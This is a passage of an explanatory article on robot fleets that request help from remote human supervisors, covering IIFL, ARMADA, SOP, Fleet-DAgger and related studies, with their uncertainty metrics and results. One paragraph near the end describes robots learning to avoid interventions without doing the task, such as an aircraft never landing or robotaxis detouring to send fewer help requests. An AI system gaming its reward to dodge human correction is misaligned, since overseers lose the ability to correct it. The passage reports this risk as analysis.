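Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons. Risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from a simulator's exact data. People also choose differently among equally good actions. If the target is above and to the right of the cube, a person may push the cube up first one time and right first the next. A network trained on both examples gives each push a 50 percent probability, so it looks very uncertain even though either push would work. The arm then gets a high score and takes up a person's time without needing help.

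Robotaxis could have the same problem. One remote assistant might send a car around a double-parked van, while another might have it wait a few seconds. Software trained on both responses might request help at every double-parked van.

The setting also assumes that people understand a new scene immediately, switch between robots without losing time, and are equally skilled. The fan-out experiments showed that understanding a scene and switching between robots can take substantial time, so the simulated returns are probably higher than human supervisors would achieve.

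### Supervisors who act differently

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that all human supervisors act alike. Its method, Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, uses a network that gives every possible action *a* in a situation *s* a number *E*(*s*, *a*), called its energy. Low energy marks a good action, so two different actions can both score well. A conventional network outputs a single action and may average the two. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average leads straight into it.

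To measure uncertainty, they train two such networks and compare which actions each considers likely. If *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two sets of probabilities, the difference between them is

*D* = average over *π*₁ of (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + average over *π*₂ of (*E*₁ − *E*₂).

The first term measures how much less probable the first network's likely actions are under the second network. The second term does the reverse. If both networks give left and right a probability of 50 percent each, *D* is zero, even if the action sampled from one is left and the action sampled from the other is right. If one gives left 90 percent and the other gives it 10 percent, *D* is about 3.5. The robot then has a high score because the networks give the same actions different probabilities, which is better evidence that the training data is sparse than a difference between sampled actions.

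In a simple maze with a fork and a side wind, the method reached the goal in all 100 trials, while conventional imitation and the energy network without corrections never reached it. In a test on four real arms, when both ways around an obstacle were equally long, one person always pushed the cube clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The new method completed about 36 tasks per trial, compared with seven for the earlier fleet method, and its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13. But it needed 37 resets, while an energy network that received no corrections needed 35, so the corrections taught the arms to reach the target more often but not to avoid failures.

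The method's best simulated result came from a cube-stacking task with four kinds of supervisor, in which the robots' policy stayed fixed while they received help. The result is evidence for better allocation of supervisors, but not for learning from varied corrections during operation. The method also took 82 times as long as a conventional network to choose an action. This added about half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels about seven meters.

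### Larger fleets in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments moved from simple pushing to household, shop and packing tasks. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) had robot arms detect their own failures. Their software compares each attempt so far with recorded demonstrations and requests help if even the most similar one differs too much. Requests go into a queue, and the next free person takes the oldest. The arm can then return to an earlier position while the person restores the scene, which makes the correction more useful for training.

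After two rounds of retraining, the share of work that needed human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method that needs a person to watch all the time. The detector remains a weak point. In one comparison, it warned of failure in 98 percent of failed attempts to pour marbles into a bowl, but in only 78 percent of failed attempts to hang up a mug. If nobody is watching, the robot gets neither help nor a correction in the other 22 percent.

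Adding robots can speed up learning without saving human time. In *SOP*, four robots reached a success rate of 80 percent in 71.7 minutes, while a single robot took 173.6 minutes. The four robots ran for a total of 287 robot-minutes. If each robot needed a person watching it constantly, as the basic form of this training requires, the larger fleet used 65 percent more human time to reach the same success rate.

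Imitating corrections also worked poorly on long tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 16 robots on eight tasks, including making tea and packing shoes. On the four tasks that took several minutes, imitation raised the average score only from 0.68 to 0.73, probably because people corrected the robots inconsistently. A method that also learned from whether each attempt succeeded reached 0.91 after four hours of operation. This method can learn from attempts that nobody corrected, though people still watched the robots and decided when to step in.

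*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further, with up to 96 robots. The robots first learned from demonstrations and corrections, which raised their average success rate over five tasks from 36 to 81 percent. But as the fleet grew, the benefit of corrections leveled off in two tasks and declined in a third. The paper suggests that people may have been unable to monitor so many robots. In a second stage, the robots learned without any new corrections. When one failed, the software searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on what those robots had done. Average success rose to 97 percent.

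People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, put the objects back, watch for danger and repair hardware. During one working day with 96 robots, the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, this alone would have kept 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. Nobody had to steer the robots, but on that assumption they needed far more staff per robot than Waymo's fleet does. A commercial packing line would avoid much of this work, because finished boxes leave and new ones arrive.

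None of these experiments measured a fleet serving customers. Hoque and colleagues name Amazon, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots get help from remote staff, but present no results from them. The closest commercial evidence comes from operators' own statements, such as Motional's report that stationary obstacles now cause a much smaller share of its requests for help. Such statements don't show how much of the change is due to learning from corrections rather than to other software improvements.

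### When the person's correction is worse

Fleet-DAgger treats the person's action as the right one. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. A correction can succeed overall even if some of its movements are worse than the robot's, but software that copies every movement will copy those too.

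The advantage of human control can disappear as robots improve. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the trained robots succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than six people doing the same tasks by remote control. The people would probably have done better with their own hands. Remote operators might still do better than robots in the rare situations where a robot fails, but giving them control because the robot is slightly uncertain could lower the chance of success.

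Robotaxi operators face another risk if they train their cars on remote assistants' advice. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer about a school bus led one car to pass it. If the company trained on that answer without checking it, other cars could become more likely to do the same. A company would need to check answers in dangerous cases before training on them, which takes more staff time.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) proposes saving human effort by automating the corrections too. A second program learns when to step in, what to do and when to return control, while a person remains as a backup. The person has less routine work but sees only the cases that both programs have handled badly or failed to recognize.

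### Fewer requests or harder ones?

The experiments show that learning can greatly reduce the help a robot needs for a familiar task. The number of requests is likely to fall faster than the time people spend on them, because robots learn common situations first. Suppose a fleet sends 900 easy requests that take 20 seconds each and 100 hard ones that take three minutes each. If learning removes nine out of ten easy requests and none of the hard ones, the number of requests falls by 81 percent but the total time falls by only 45 percent, and the average time per request rises from 36 seconds to 104.

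Longer sessions also mean longer waits if the operator cuts staff until the remaining staff are as busy as before. An average wait of 1.5 session lengths, as in the example of one assistant with 20 cars, would grow from 54 seconds to more than two and a half minutes. The staff would also need more skill. Yu and colleagues found that the failures remaining after training came mostly from misperception, such as misjudging how a mug was turned, which more examples of the right movement could not fully correct.

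A drop in interventions also doesn't always mean that a robot is improving. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a robot can learn to avoid interventions without doing its task. For example, if people correct an aircraft only when it is about to land badly, it can avoid every correction by never landing. Similarly, if a robotaxi company rewarded its software for sending fewer requests, its cars could take long detours to avoid needing help. The company would also have to measure completed trips, delays and unsafe maneuvers.

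A shared policy also makes the robots' failures less independent. The robots in *SOP* received updated software within seconds or tens of seconds, but an update can make a policy worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with only eight robots lowered the success rate on two tasks. If a bad update reached a whole fleet at once, every robot could start needing help in the same situations, and a staff that had shrunk as the robots improved would have to handle the extra requests. An operator can limit this risk by updating a few robots first and comparing their help requests and failures with those of the rest.
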